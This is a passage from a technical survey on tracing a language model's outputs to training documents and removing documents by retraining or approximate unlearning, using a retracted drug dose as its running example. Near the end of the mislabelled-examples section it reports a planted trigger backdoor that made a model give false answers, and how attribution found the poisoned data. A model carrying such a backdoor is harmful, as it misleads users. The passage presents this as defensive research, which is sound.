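### Inverting the Hessian of a large model

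The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The usual substitutes are K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and its refinement EK-FAC. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates the approximations they make:

1. They treat the network as if it were linear in its weights and keep only the curvature of the loss in the network's outputs. This avoids second derivatives that make the inversion unstable.
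2. They ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
3. Within a layer, they assume that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's matrix then factors into two small ones, which a computer can invert separately. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million.

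EK-FAC then corrects the estimated amount of curvature in each direction, which takes one more pass over the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). The inversion only has to be done once, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that all later queries can share it. Each query still requires a search, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the query has to be multiplied with the gradient of every training example under consideration.

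The assumption that training ended at a unique minimum remains a problem however H is approximated. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that influence functions describe a small local change to the existing model, whereas retraining can lead to quite different weights. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that the calculation can measure something meaningful even if it doesn't match the result of retraining.

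### Alternatives to the influence function

The alternative that needs the least compute leaves out H⁻¹ and multiplies ∇f by ∇L(z). Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that this product, called gradient similarity, approximates the effect of one further training step on z. TracIn sums this product over several points during training. Other methods, such as TRAK and TrackStar, compress the gradients with random projections so that they fit on disk, and correct them with a simplified H.

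Another approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output, and fit a regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, say such methods give some of the best results but rule them out for pre-training, where even one run is expensive.

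A regression with one coefficient per example also cannot represent effects that depend on which examples appear together. In a case from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model gives an answer only if its data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. All four groups play the same role, so a method that treats them alike gives them equal scores. Groups 1 and 3 then have the same total score as groups 1 and 2, although only the first pair produces the answer.

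Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through the training run. They multiply each example's loss by an importance weight, initially 1, and work backwards through every training step to find how changing each importance weight would change the final model's output.

The one-weight model described earlier starts at 0, moves halfway towards 40 and then halfway towards 4, and ends at 12. If the first row has importance a, the first step takes the weight to 20a and the second takes it to 10a + 2. The derivative with respect to a is 10, so the method predicts that dropping the row, which changes a from 1 to 0, would lower the result from 12 to 2. Retraining without the row also gives 2.

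Predictions for groups of rows can be wrong even when the derivatives are exact. The derivative for the second row is −8, so the predicted weight without either row is 12 − 10 + 8 = 10. With no data, the weight would actually have stayed at 0.

For each output it explains, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and access to the intermediate states of training. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), who present the data attribution library *Bergson*, note that developers of open models often release only the final weights. In that case, outsiders can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they do themselves. The same applies to SOURCE, a method that needs less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant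 within each.

### Testing the estimates against retrained models

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the output of interest, such as the loss on a test question.
3. Predict the same output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Repeat this for other outputs and take the average.

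The score is Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)) when there are no ties, where m is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual ranks. If a method ranks four subsets correctly except for swapping the middle two, Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A score near 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. Because only the order counts, a method can score well even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

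Recent results come from small models or from fine-tuning, because the test needs hundreds of training runs. Quirke and colleagues used 400 retrained models to compare four methods on GPT-2, which has about 125 million weights. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2, but averaged its scores over ten models.

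| Model | Method | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, a small image classifier | MAGIC | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9 | Earlier methods | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | MAGIC | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | MAGIC | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | SOURCE | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | EK-FAC | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
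| GPT-2 | TrackStar | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | EK-FAC, ten models | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |

Ilyas and Engstrom's scores in the table are for leaving out a random 1% of the data. MAGIC became less accurate as they left out more, up to 20%, as expected of a method that extrapolates from tiny changes. On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

The two EK-FAC scores differ partly because of chance in training. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random weights or use the examples in a different order. Vary and colleagues divided the variation between runs on the same subset by the variation between subsets. This ratio, λ, was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 3.43 for the image classifier, so the image classifier's outputs depended more on chance than on which half of the data was used to train it. If a method's true correlation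 with the average outcome is r, its measured correlation will be only about r/√(1 + λ/R) in a test that trains R models per subset. A perfect method would score about 0.48 on the image classifier with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

MAGIC's tests avoid the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. MAGIC therefore estimates how one particular model would have behaved without a document, whereas most methods estimate how models trained without it would behave on average. A pharmacy needs the estimate for the model it is using, while a developer planning the next model needs the average. The average can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) identifies examples that greatly change the spread of outputs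 across runs without necessarily changing their mean.

Quirke and colleagues ran only one check on a larger model. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped it answer biosecurity questions. Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This confirms that the top 10% included tokens that mattered, but not that MAGIC ranked the tokens within it correctly.

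### Matching text, stated facts and influence

Searching the training data for the words of an answer is much faster than any of these methods. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data run to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because the index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows.

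Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a model's answer, or even as evidence for that answer. A model might have learned "40 mg" from a table and never been affected by the page that contains the same sentence as its answer. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer code passages first after the variables were renamed, because each new name breaks the match.

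A document that states a fact may still have had little effect on the model's answer. Chang and colleagues compared stating a fact with influencing the answer, using a model with 8 billion weights. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched all 365 million passages of the model's pre-training data and checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

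| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar, based on gradients | 51.5% | 2.11% |

In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. A finished model may gain little from a fact it has already learned, so this measure could understate what the fact-stating sentences contributed during training. Still, many of TrackStar's choices plausibly affected the answer without stating anything relevant. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model's answer, Addis Ababa, seems to have been a guess based on the name.

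Backward tracing can do only so much for retraction, because when a model puts together a wrong answer from names and common associations, there may be no false document to withdraw. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. The top ten passages included one that stated the model's answer for only 28.5% of these questions, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. More often, the passages mentioned only part of what the question was about.

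Repetition also makes the right documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing. Keyword search did well throughout, though the invented names made this easy.

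Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Its gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of another loss, −log(p/(1 − p)). When a model has learned a fact well enough that p = 0.99 on the words that state it, the usual gradient on those words is a hundredth of the alternative. The standard methods then average those few words with the rest of the document. Using the alternative loss and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the recovered share by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

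Changing the loss also helped on an older benchmark described in *TRAK* (2023), which uses facts that a model answers correctly only after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. For TRAK, this lowered accuracy on the facts by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the alternative. For EK-FAC, the alternative loss and the ten-token limit together increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

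### Finding mislabelled and false examples

An example with a wrong label tends to strongly influence the model's loss on that example, because nothing else in the data supports the label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends ranking examples by this self-influence and having people check the highest-ranked ones, which doesn't require anyone to have noticed a wrong output first. *f-INE* (2025) applied the same idea to handwritten digits, 20% of them mislabelled, using a version of self-influence that accounts for randomness in training. This version found the mislabelled digits about as well as TracIn and better than TRAK or ordinary influence functions.

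Self-influence works less well for an error that has spread. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, the self-influence of the 10 is (4 − 10)²/5 = 7.2, four times that of the 1. In 1, 2, 3, 10, 10, each ten scores 4.6 and the 1 scores 3.5. Each ten pulls the mean toward the other, so neither stands out. A wrong dose that a hundred websites have copied would be hard to find this way.

Correct but unusual examples also rank highly. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) examined the ten training examples that contributed most to a particular mistake. All ten had wrong labels in the handwritten digit data, but only three did in the chest X-ray data, where the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Deleting all ten X-rays would have removed seven correctly labelled scans, perhaps of the kind the model most needed.

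Li and colleagues found that the choice of f affects how well a method finds mislabelled training examples. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures, about 20% of them with wrong labels, and looked for the training examples that most harmed its predictions on 5,000 pictures with verified labels. When f was the loss, 54% of the tenth of training pictures that TracIn ranked most harmful had wrong labels. When f was the model's raw score for the correct class, 83% did. For another method, which approximates the inverse Hessian, switching from the loss to the raw score lowered the figure from 65% to 49%.

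Removing the 4,500 pictures on TracIn's better list and retraining improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. About 760 of those pictures had correct labels, and the list left out more than half of the roughly 9,000 pictures with wrong labels.

They found the same dependence in a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on science questions with written explanations. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that belonged to different questions. They scored each ranking of the training examples from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the faulty examples come first. Rankings based on the answer token scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding wrong answers, while those based on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.60 when based on the explanation and 0.24 when based on the answer. To find the source of a wrong dose,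 the developer should therefore measure the probability of the number itself, not the loss on the whole reply.

In another test, Li and colleagues planted training examples that taught the model to give false answers when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The attack worked 80.9% of the time. When they retrained the model without the 10% of the data that TracIn ranked highest, the attack worked about 5% of the time, with little change in accuracy elsewhere. The planted examples all taught one distinctive behaviour, which makes them easier to find than a single wrong figure in an otherwise ordinary paper.

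### From a withdrawn document forward

A program can calculate the influence formula starting from either an output or a training document. For backward tracing, it computes H⁻¹∇f once for the output and multiplies it by the gradient of every training document. Chang and colleagues stored compressed gradients for all 365 million of their training documents in 87 terabytes. For forward tracing, the program would compute H⁻¹∇L(z) once for the withdrawn paper, which estimates how all the weights would change without that paper, and multiply it by ∇f for each output. There is no finite list of a language model's possible outputs, so somebody has to choose which ones to test.

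*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) proposes a method that would suit this task. It calculates each source's effect on the weights in advance. To test an output, it compares two runs of the model, one with the source's effect slightly increased and one with it slightly reduced, without computing new gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from an output to the training data. It nudges the model towards and away from the output and ranks training examples by how much their loss changes.

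With the two-run method, checking a million logged answers against one retracted paper would take two million runs. A pharmacy service could reduce this by testing only its questions about the drug. It would still need a threshold for how large an effect counts, because almost every document has a tiny estimated effect on almost every output. A low threshold would flag many answers that the paper did not change, and a high threshold would miss some that it did change. One paper among billions of documents may also change an answer by less than the chance variation between training runs, unless few other documents mention the drug.

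Retraining the model once without the paper would avoid the need for influence estimates. Anyone could then ask the original and retrained models the same questions, including ones nobody had thought of at the time of the retraction.

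## Removing a document by retraining without it

Retraining a model without the withdrawn paper is a repair as well as a measurement, because the developer can replace the old model with the new one. Exact unlearning means producing that retrained model, or another from the same distribution. Much of the work on it responds to privacy law, which lets people demand that a company erase their data. Correcting a wrong dose may require less. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Unlearning* that their guarantee is far stricter than a developer needs just to undo the damage that bad data did to a model's accuracy.

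The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples. Let A be the training procedure, D the data and F the forget set, which holds the examples to remove. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model A(D) and returns a new one. It is exact if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ R] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R]

The one-weight model from earlier starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each row. Suppose it trains on 40, 4 and 8 in a random order, and somebody then withdraws the 40. Retraining on the other two rows ends at 5 if the 4 comes first (0, 2, 5) and at 4 if the 8 comes first (0, 4, 4). An exact procedure must therefore return 5 half the time and 4 half the time. A procedure that always returned 5 would fail the definition, even though retraining could have produced that result.

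### Why the weights cannot prove it

A weight of 5 does not show that anybody removed the 40, because the rows 40, 0 and 0 also lead to 5 (0, 20, 10, 5). *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about neural networks. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could replace every batch in the original run's log that contains the withdrawn paper with one that doesn't but would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. The old model, with its weights unchanged, would then appear to have been trained without the paper.

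Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, so a developer can only give an auditor evidence of having run a particular algorithm. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forgeries are easy to detect because the substitute batches do not reproduce the gradients closely enough. To detect them this way, an auditor needs the log and the ability to repeat the steps, not just the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer carried out the unlearning procedure, with defences against two known kinds of forgery.

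A developer who simply wants to remove the wrong dose has no reason to forge evidence of the removal. But the pharmacy that rents the model has to take the developer's word or ask for such evidence.

### Shards, slices and votes

Retraining a large model for every withdrawal would take far too much computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the work with a method they call SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to adopt it before the first withdrawal:

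1. Split the data at random into S shards, with each document in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. Continue on the first two slices together, save again, and so on until the model has used the whole shard.
4. To answer a question, ask all S models and take a majority vote.

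When a journal retracts a paper, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain it, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there without the paper. The other models don't need retraining because they were not trained on it.

Slicing saves less work than sharding, which divides the work for a single withdrawal by S. With four slices, the stages of training process 1, 2, 3 and 4 slices, or 10 in total. Withdrawing a paper in the last slice requires redoing 4 of the 10, while withdrawing one in the first requires redoing all of them. The average is 7.5. However many slices there are, the average stays above two-thirds of the full work.

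The saving shrinks as withdrawals accumulate. A given shard escapes one random withdrawal with probability 1 − 1/S and escapes K of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. If the developer handles all K together, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

For 20 shards, this gives:

| Withdrawals | Expected shards to retrain, of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
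| 100 | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three withdrawals per shard, or 60 here, beyond which the developer might as well retrain everything. Removing retracted papers would far exceed that limit, since one public training collection holds about 12,200 of them by Gracia's estimate. Sharding still helps when withdrawals arrive one at a time, because each affects a single shard. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, so that most requests fall on a few shards. A developer could, for example, group scientific papers that already carry an expression of concern.

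Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 withdrawals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 withdrawals from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task with photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining for 39 withdrawals was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs with the right category among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

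Starting each model from one already trained on public data narrowed the gap. With ten shards on a smaller photograph task, top-five accuracy fell by less than 1 point and top-one accuracy by about 4 points. But the public data is outside the shards, so removing a document from it still means retraining from scratch.

In a language model, the split would hurt recall of rare facts most. If only one document in the collection gives the right dose of a drug, only one of the twenty models learns it, and the other nineteen can outvote that model.

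### Withdrawals that respond to the model

SISA meets the definition of exact unlearning only if the choice of what to withdraw is independent of how the documents were assigned to shards. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) show in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that this condition can fail when people choose what to withdraw after seeing the model's answers.

In their example, the data contain every item exactly twice and are split into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table containing only the items in that shard. The vote is right only if at least two of the three models contain the item, so its two copies have to be in different shards, which is true of about two-thirds of the items. Suppose people withdraw exactly the items that the vote gets right. The remaining items all have both copies in one shard, so the vote gets every one of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would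 split the remaining data afresh, and the vote would then get about two-thirds of those items right.

Nothing was wrong with the lost items, so the effect resembles over-retraction. Retractions may well depend on a model's answers in this way, since a chatbot that keeps repeating an error can lead people to discover it.

A new random split restores the guarantee but requires retraining every shard. Gupta and colleagues propose adding noise to what the developer publishes, so that it reveals very little about the split. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any single input can change the probabilities of a program's outputs. Their proof requires too much noise for most realistic settings, but in experiments on three image datasets, modest noise was enough to defeat an attack that worked against ordinary SISA.

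### Replaying a logged training run

Language model developers normally train one model on all their data, and recent work looks for ways to remove documents while still training that way. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) treats training as a program that a developer can run again. During the original run, the developer saves occasional checkpoints and logs which examples went into each small batch, along with the random seed, learning rate and step number. To remove a document, the developer loads the last checkpoint from before the document was first used and repeats the logged steps, replacing the document in each batch with a dummy text that contributes nothing to the loss.

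X tested this on three models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. Each replayed model matched a separately run reference in every bit, including the optimizer's internal state, which affects any later training. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the replay left out 400 of 4,000 examples. The logs for the largest model took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

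"The model trained without this document" can refer to more than one model. When X dropped the withdrawn rows and packed the remaining ones into new batches, the weights differed from those of a run that left the withdrawn rows' slots empty, although both runs used the same remaining data. Replay is therefore exact only if the intended model is the one the original run would have produced with those slots empty.

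Resuming from a checkpoint saved before the first withdrawn document saves little time unless the withdrawn documents came late in training. If m of them sit at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1), which is half the run for one document and 95% for twenty. If training makes five passes, every document appears in the first, so the developer must repeat at least 80% of the run. Removing a random 5% of the examples from the largest model took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original run.

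All three runs continued training existing public models on a single graphics processor. A wrong dose learned during the original pre-training would remain in the model, because no such log exists for that stage. X did not test training spread over many processors, where exact repetition is harder to guarantee.

### Modules that a developer can take out

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides the model itself. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers usually train all the experts together on all the data. For FlexOlmo, the developer first trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner of a further dataset then copies the public model's expert, freezes everything else, and trains the copy on that dataset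 alone. Because every copy learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the developer can later combine the copies without training them together.

The router holds one list of numbers for each expert and compares each list with the token. Removing a dataset means deleting its expert and that expert's list, with no further training.

The full model has 37 billion weights and seven removable experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

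Adjusting the router after combining the experts is optional and weakens the guarantee, because the entries for the remaining experts are set while the expert that is later removed is still in place. Shi and colleagues got their best average with this step. The version without it scored 51.3.

If the dose paper is in the academic set, deleting that set's expert to remove one error also discards everything the model learned from the other papers there. The developer could instead retrain the expert without the paper, on about 50 billion tokens. This would be much less work than retraining the whole model, but it would not undo what the model learned from copies of the dose in the public web text, which has no removable expert of its own.

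Other designs also need care with the parts that experts share. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines finished models and can remove them again, but it recommends a different way of averaging their shared weights if the developer needs perfect unlearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, removes them, and then lightly cleans up the remaining weights. This removed about as much of the knowledge as the strongest methods for altering a finished model, but it is not exact unlearning.

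### Certified removal for simpler models

For some simple models, a developer can calculate the effect of a withdrawal without repeating any training. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow the result to differ from a retrained model by a stated amount. Write U for the model after removal and A for the model retrained without the example. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set R of possible models,

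Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with U and A exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, which Guo and colleagues used in several experiments, no set of models can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from an allowance of 1 in 10,000.

Their method is close to the influence function, but it changes the weights instead of only predicting the change, and it measures the curvature on the remaining data. To remove 10 from the earlier list 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, it divides the gradient, −6, by four instead of five. The new weight is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, exactly the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

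The step is exact when the loss is a sum of squares. For other losses it leaves a small remainder, and even a tiny one can reveal that an example was once in the data. Guo and colleagues hide the remainder by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The remainders add up over successive removals, and when a bound on their total exceeds what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

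For a model that recognises scenes in photographs, a removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The model's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% when it was set up to support more than 10,000 removals before retraining.

The proof requires a loss with a single minimum, so it cannot cover changes to the weights throughout a language model. It can cover a simple final layer on top of a network whose own training data nobody will withdraw. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Unseen Threat* that even when a certificate applies, a model within small ε and δ of a retrained one can still differ from it on slightly altered versions of the removed examples. In a test on small photographs, for more than 7% of the removed pictures, the model still recognised altered copies that a retrained model got wrong.

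### When other documents repeat the error

If the developer retrains the model from scratch without the dose paper, the unlearning is exact. But the new model may still give the pharmacist the same wrong answer, "40 mg", because the drug table, two review articles and a page of exam notes all contain that figure.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to remove the influence of particular examples, the forget set. Its target is a model trained on everything else, which matches the definition of exact unlearning. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, where the target is a model trained without any example of it. The two targets are the same if the forget set contains every such example.

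A score from earlier work measures how much untraining can achieve. It is the probability that a model trained with an example gives that example's answer, minus the probability for a model trained without it. If models trained with the dose paper say "40 mg" 90% of the time and models trained without it do so 86% of the time, the paper's score is 0.04. Exact removal of the paper would therefore lower the rate only to 86%.

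A model can reproduce text it was not trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from their mathematics set and counted a document as reproduced if any of ten continuations nearly matched it. The public model, which had not been trained on that set, reproduced 0.1% of the documents, apparently because their openings made the rest predictable. The model trained on the set reproduced 1.6%.

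To remove the claim, the developer has to put every document that teaches it into the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible in practice to specify the complete set. A search for "40 mg" would miss "one large tablet daily" and any text in which an older model had paraphrased the dose. The search would also find the retraction notice, which should stay in the data.

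Some documents that repeat a claim provide independent evidence for it. If the manufacturer had measured the same dose independently, a model would be right to keep stating it after the paper's retraction. Stored justifications would distinguish that measurement from a row copied out of the paper, but retraining has no such record, and the model learns from both in the same way. The developer needs to know where each document's figure came from before choosing the forget set. The pharmacist's purchasing report, which repeats the dose without citing a source, would probably stay in the data.

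## Approximate unlearning and the editing of single facts

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a model has to adjust its existing weights instead. Approximate unlearning makes the model behave roughly as if it had never been trained on the forget set, while knowledge editing changes its answer to one factual question.

What counts as success depends on the goal. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that has learned to recognise many circles and a few stars. A developer wants to remove three training examples, two circles and a star. Untraining removes only what these examples contributed. The model still recognises the two circles because it learned about circles from all the others, but it no longer recognises the star. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

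They count removing mislabelled or outdated examples as untraining, and removing an error given a sample of its instances as unlearning. A retraction falls between the two, since it should cover every document that took the figure from the paper but leave out any independent measurement that supports that figure.

Sometimes untraining requires no change. If a model trained without the paper would give the same answers as the present one, the present model is already a good approximation of it, and a method that visibly changes the answers has overcorrected.

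### How the methods change a model

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write as

L_forget(θ) + λ·L_retain(θ)

The forget term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain term is low when it does well on other text, and λ sets the balance between the two. The simplest forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. The method is called gradient ascent when this term is used alone and gradient difference when a retain term is added.

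A model with one weight, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, settles at their mean, 4. Retraining without the 10 would give 2.5. Gradient ascent on the 10 pushes the weight down without ever stopping, because the loss on the 10 keeps growing with distance. Gradient difference adds a retain term, the loss on the other four numbers. If all five losses count equally, the weight stops at 0, which is below the retrained value. Halving the forget term gives 1.4, which is still too low. Gradient difference therefore suppresses an example instead of undoing its effect, unless somebody happens to stop it at the right moment.

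Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down by itself. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to a text in the forget set, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β controls how sharply the slowdown sets in. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). That multiplier starts at 1. With β = 1, the setting that Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, used, it has dropped to 0.18 by the time p is a tenth of p₀, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. In gradient ascent it stays at 1 throughout, which is one reason why gradient ascent so easily wrecks a model.

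A third family scrambles the model's internal state. Representation misdirection (RMU) picks one layer and minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the layer's output in the model being repaired, h₀ is its output in the original model, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is other text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. The later layers receive something close to noise on forget-set text and the same input as before on other text.

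Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, used RMU to remove hazardous biology from Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad exam fell by less than three percentage points, but its score on that exam's college medicine questions fell from 57.8% to 44.3%. A related method, which turns the internal state away from its original direction, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 28.0% and left the college medicine score at 56.8%. So the damage to neighbouring knowledge was avoidable, but a developer who looked only at the overall exam score would hardly have noticed it.

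The forget sets in this study did not have to come from the training data. A language model wrote textbook chapters given only the name of a subject, and for the Harry Potter novels these chapters worked better than excerpts from the books. The method removes a subject regardless of where the model learned it, so a forget set of generated text about the pharmacy's drug would probably weaken the kidney warning along with the wrong dose.

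Damage can also reach subjects that seem unrelated. A network has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, and an update that shifts one direction also shifts those that overlap with it. Li and colleagues found that removing one entity, such as a person or a brand, degraded others that shared such directions, even without an obvious connection in meaning. The model often still answered questions about the damaged entity fluently, but wrongly. Ordinary checks miss this because they test only what the model was supposed to forget. A developer can look for entities at risk beforehand by comparing their internal representations; Li and colleagues flag a pair if the similarity reaches 0.9 in any layer.

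### What the tests can miss

Untraining is judged by comparing the result with a retrained model. Hsu and colleagues list several ways to do this, including accuracy, membership inference attacks and relearning time. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given example. Relearning time is the number of passes through the forget set that a model needs to learn it again. If a model relearns the dose paper much faster than a retrained model would, it has probably kept some of the paper's content.

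Triantafillou and colleagues point out that membership inference is the wrong test for whether a claim has been removed. The attack may fail to identify any document in the forget set as training data, while the model can still reproduce the claim because it learned it from other documents.

Tests that repeat the wording of the forget set are easy to pass. Suppose that a model answers "40 mg" with probability 0.6, "forty milligrams" with 0.2, "4 mg" with 0.1 and something else with 0.1. If unlearning reduces the probability of "40 mg" to zero and the others rise in proportion, "forty milligrams" now has probability 0.5, so the model still gives the wrong dose half the time. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models stopped producing the target text after gradient ascent or NPO, but still produced paraphrases that contained the same knowledge. Whether that is a failure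 again depends on the goal, since someone who only wanted to stop a model from reciting a copyrighted sentence might be satisfied.

Image models show similar traces. Hsu and colleagues' models still recognised altered copies of removed pictures, a problem across existing unlearning methods. Further training that penalised this recognition reduced it. For a pharmacy, the lesson is to test the model's answers about the dose with many wordings and with questions that take several steps of reasoning. Passing all of these tests is evidence only about the questions asked.

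### Errors that developers have only partly identified

A developer will rarely find every document that repeats a retracted claim. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this problem its name and measured how much of an error a developer has to find. They planted two kinds of error in collections of labelled pictures:

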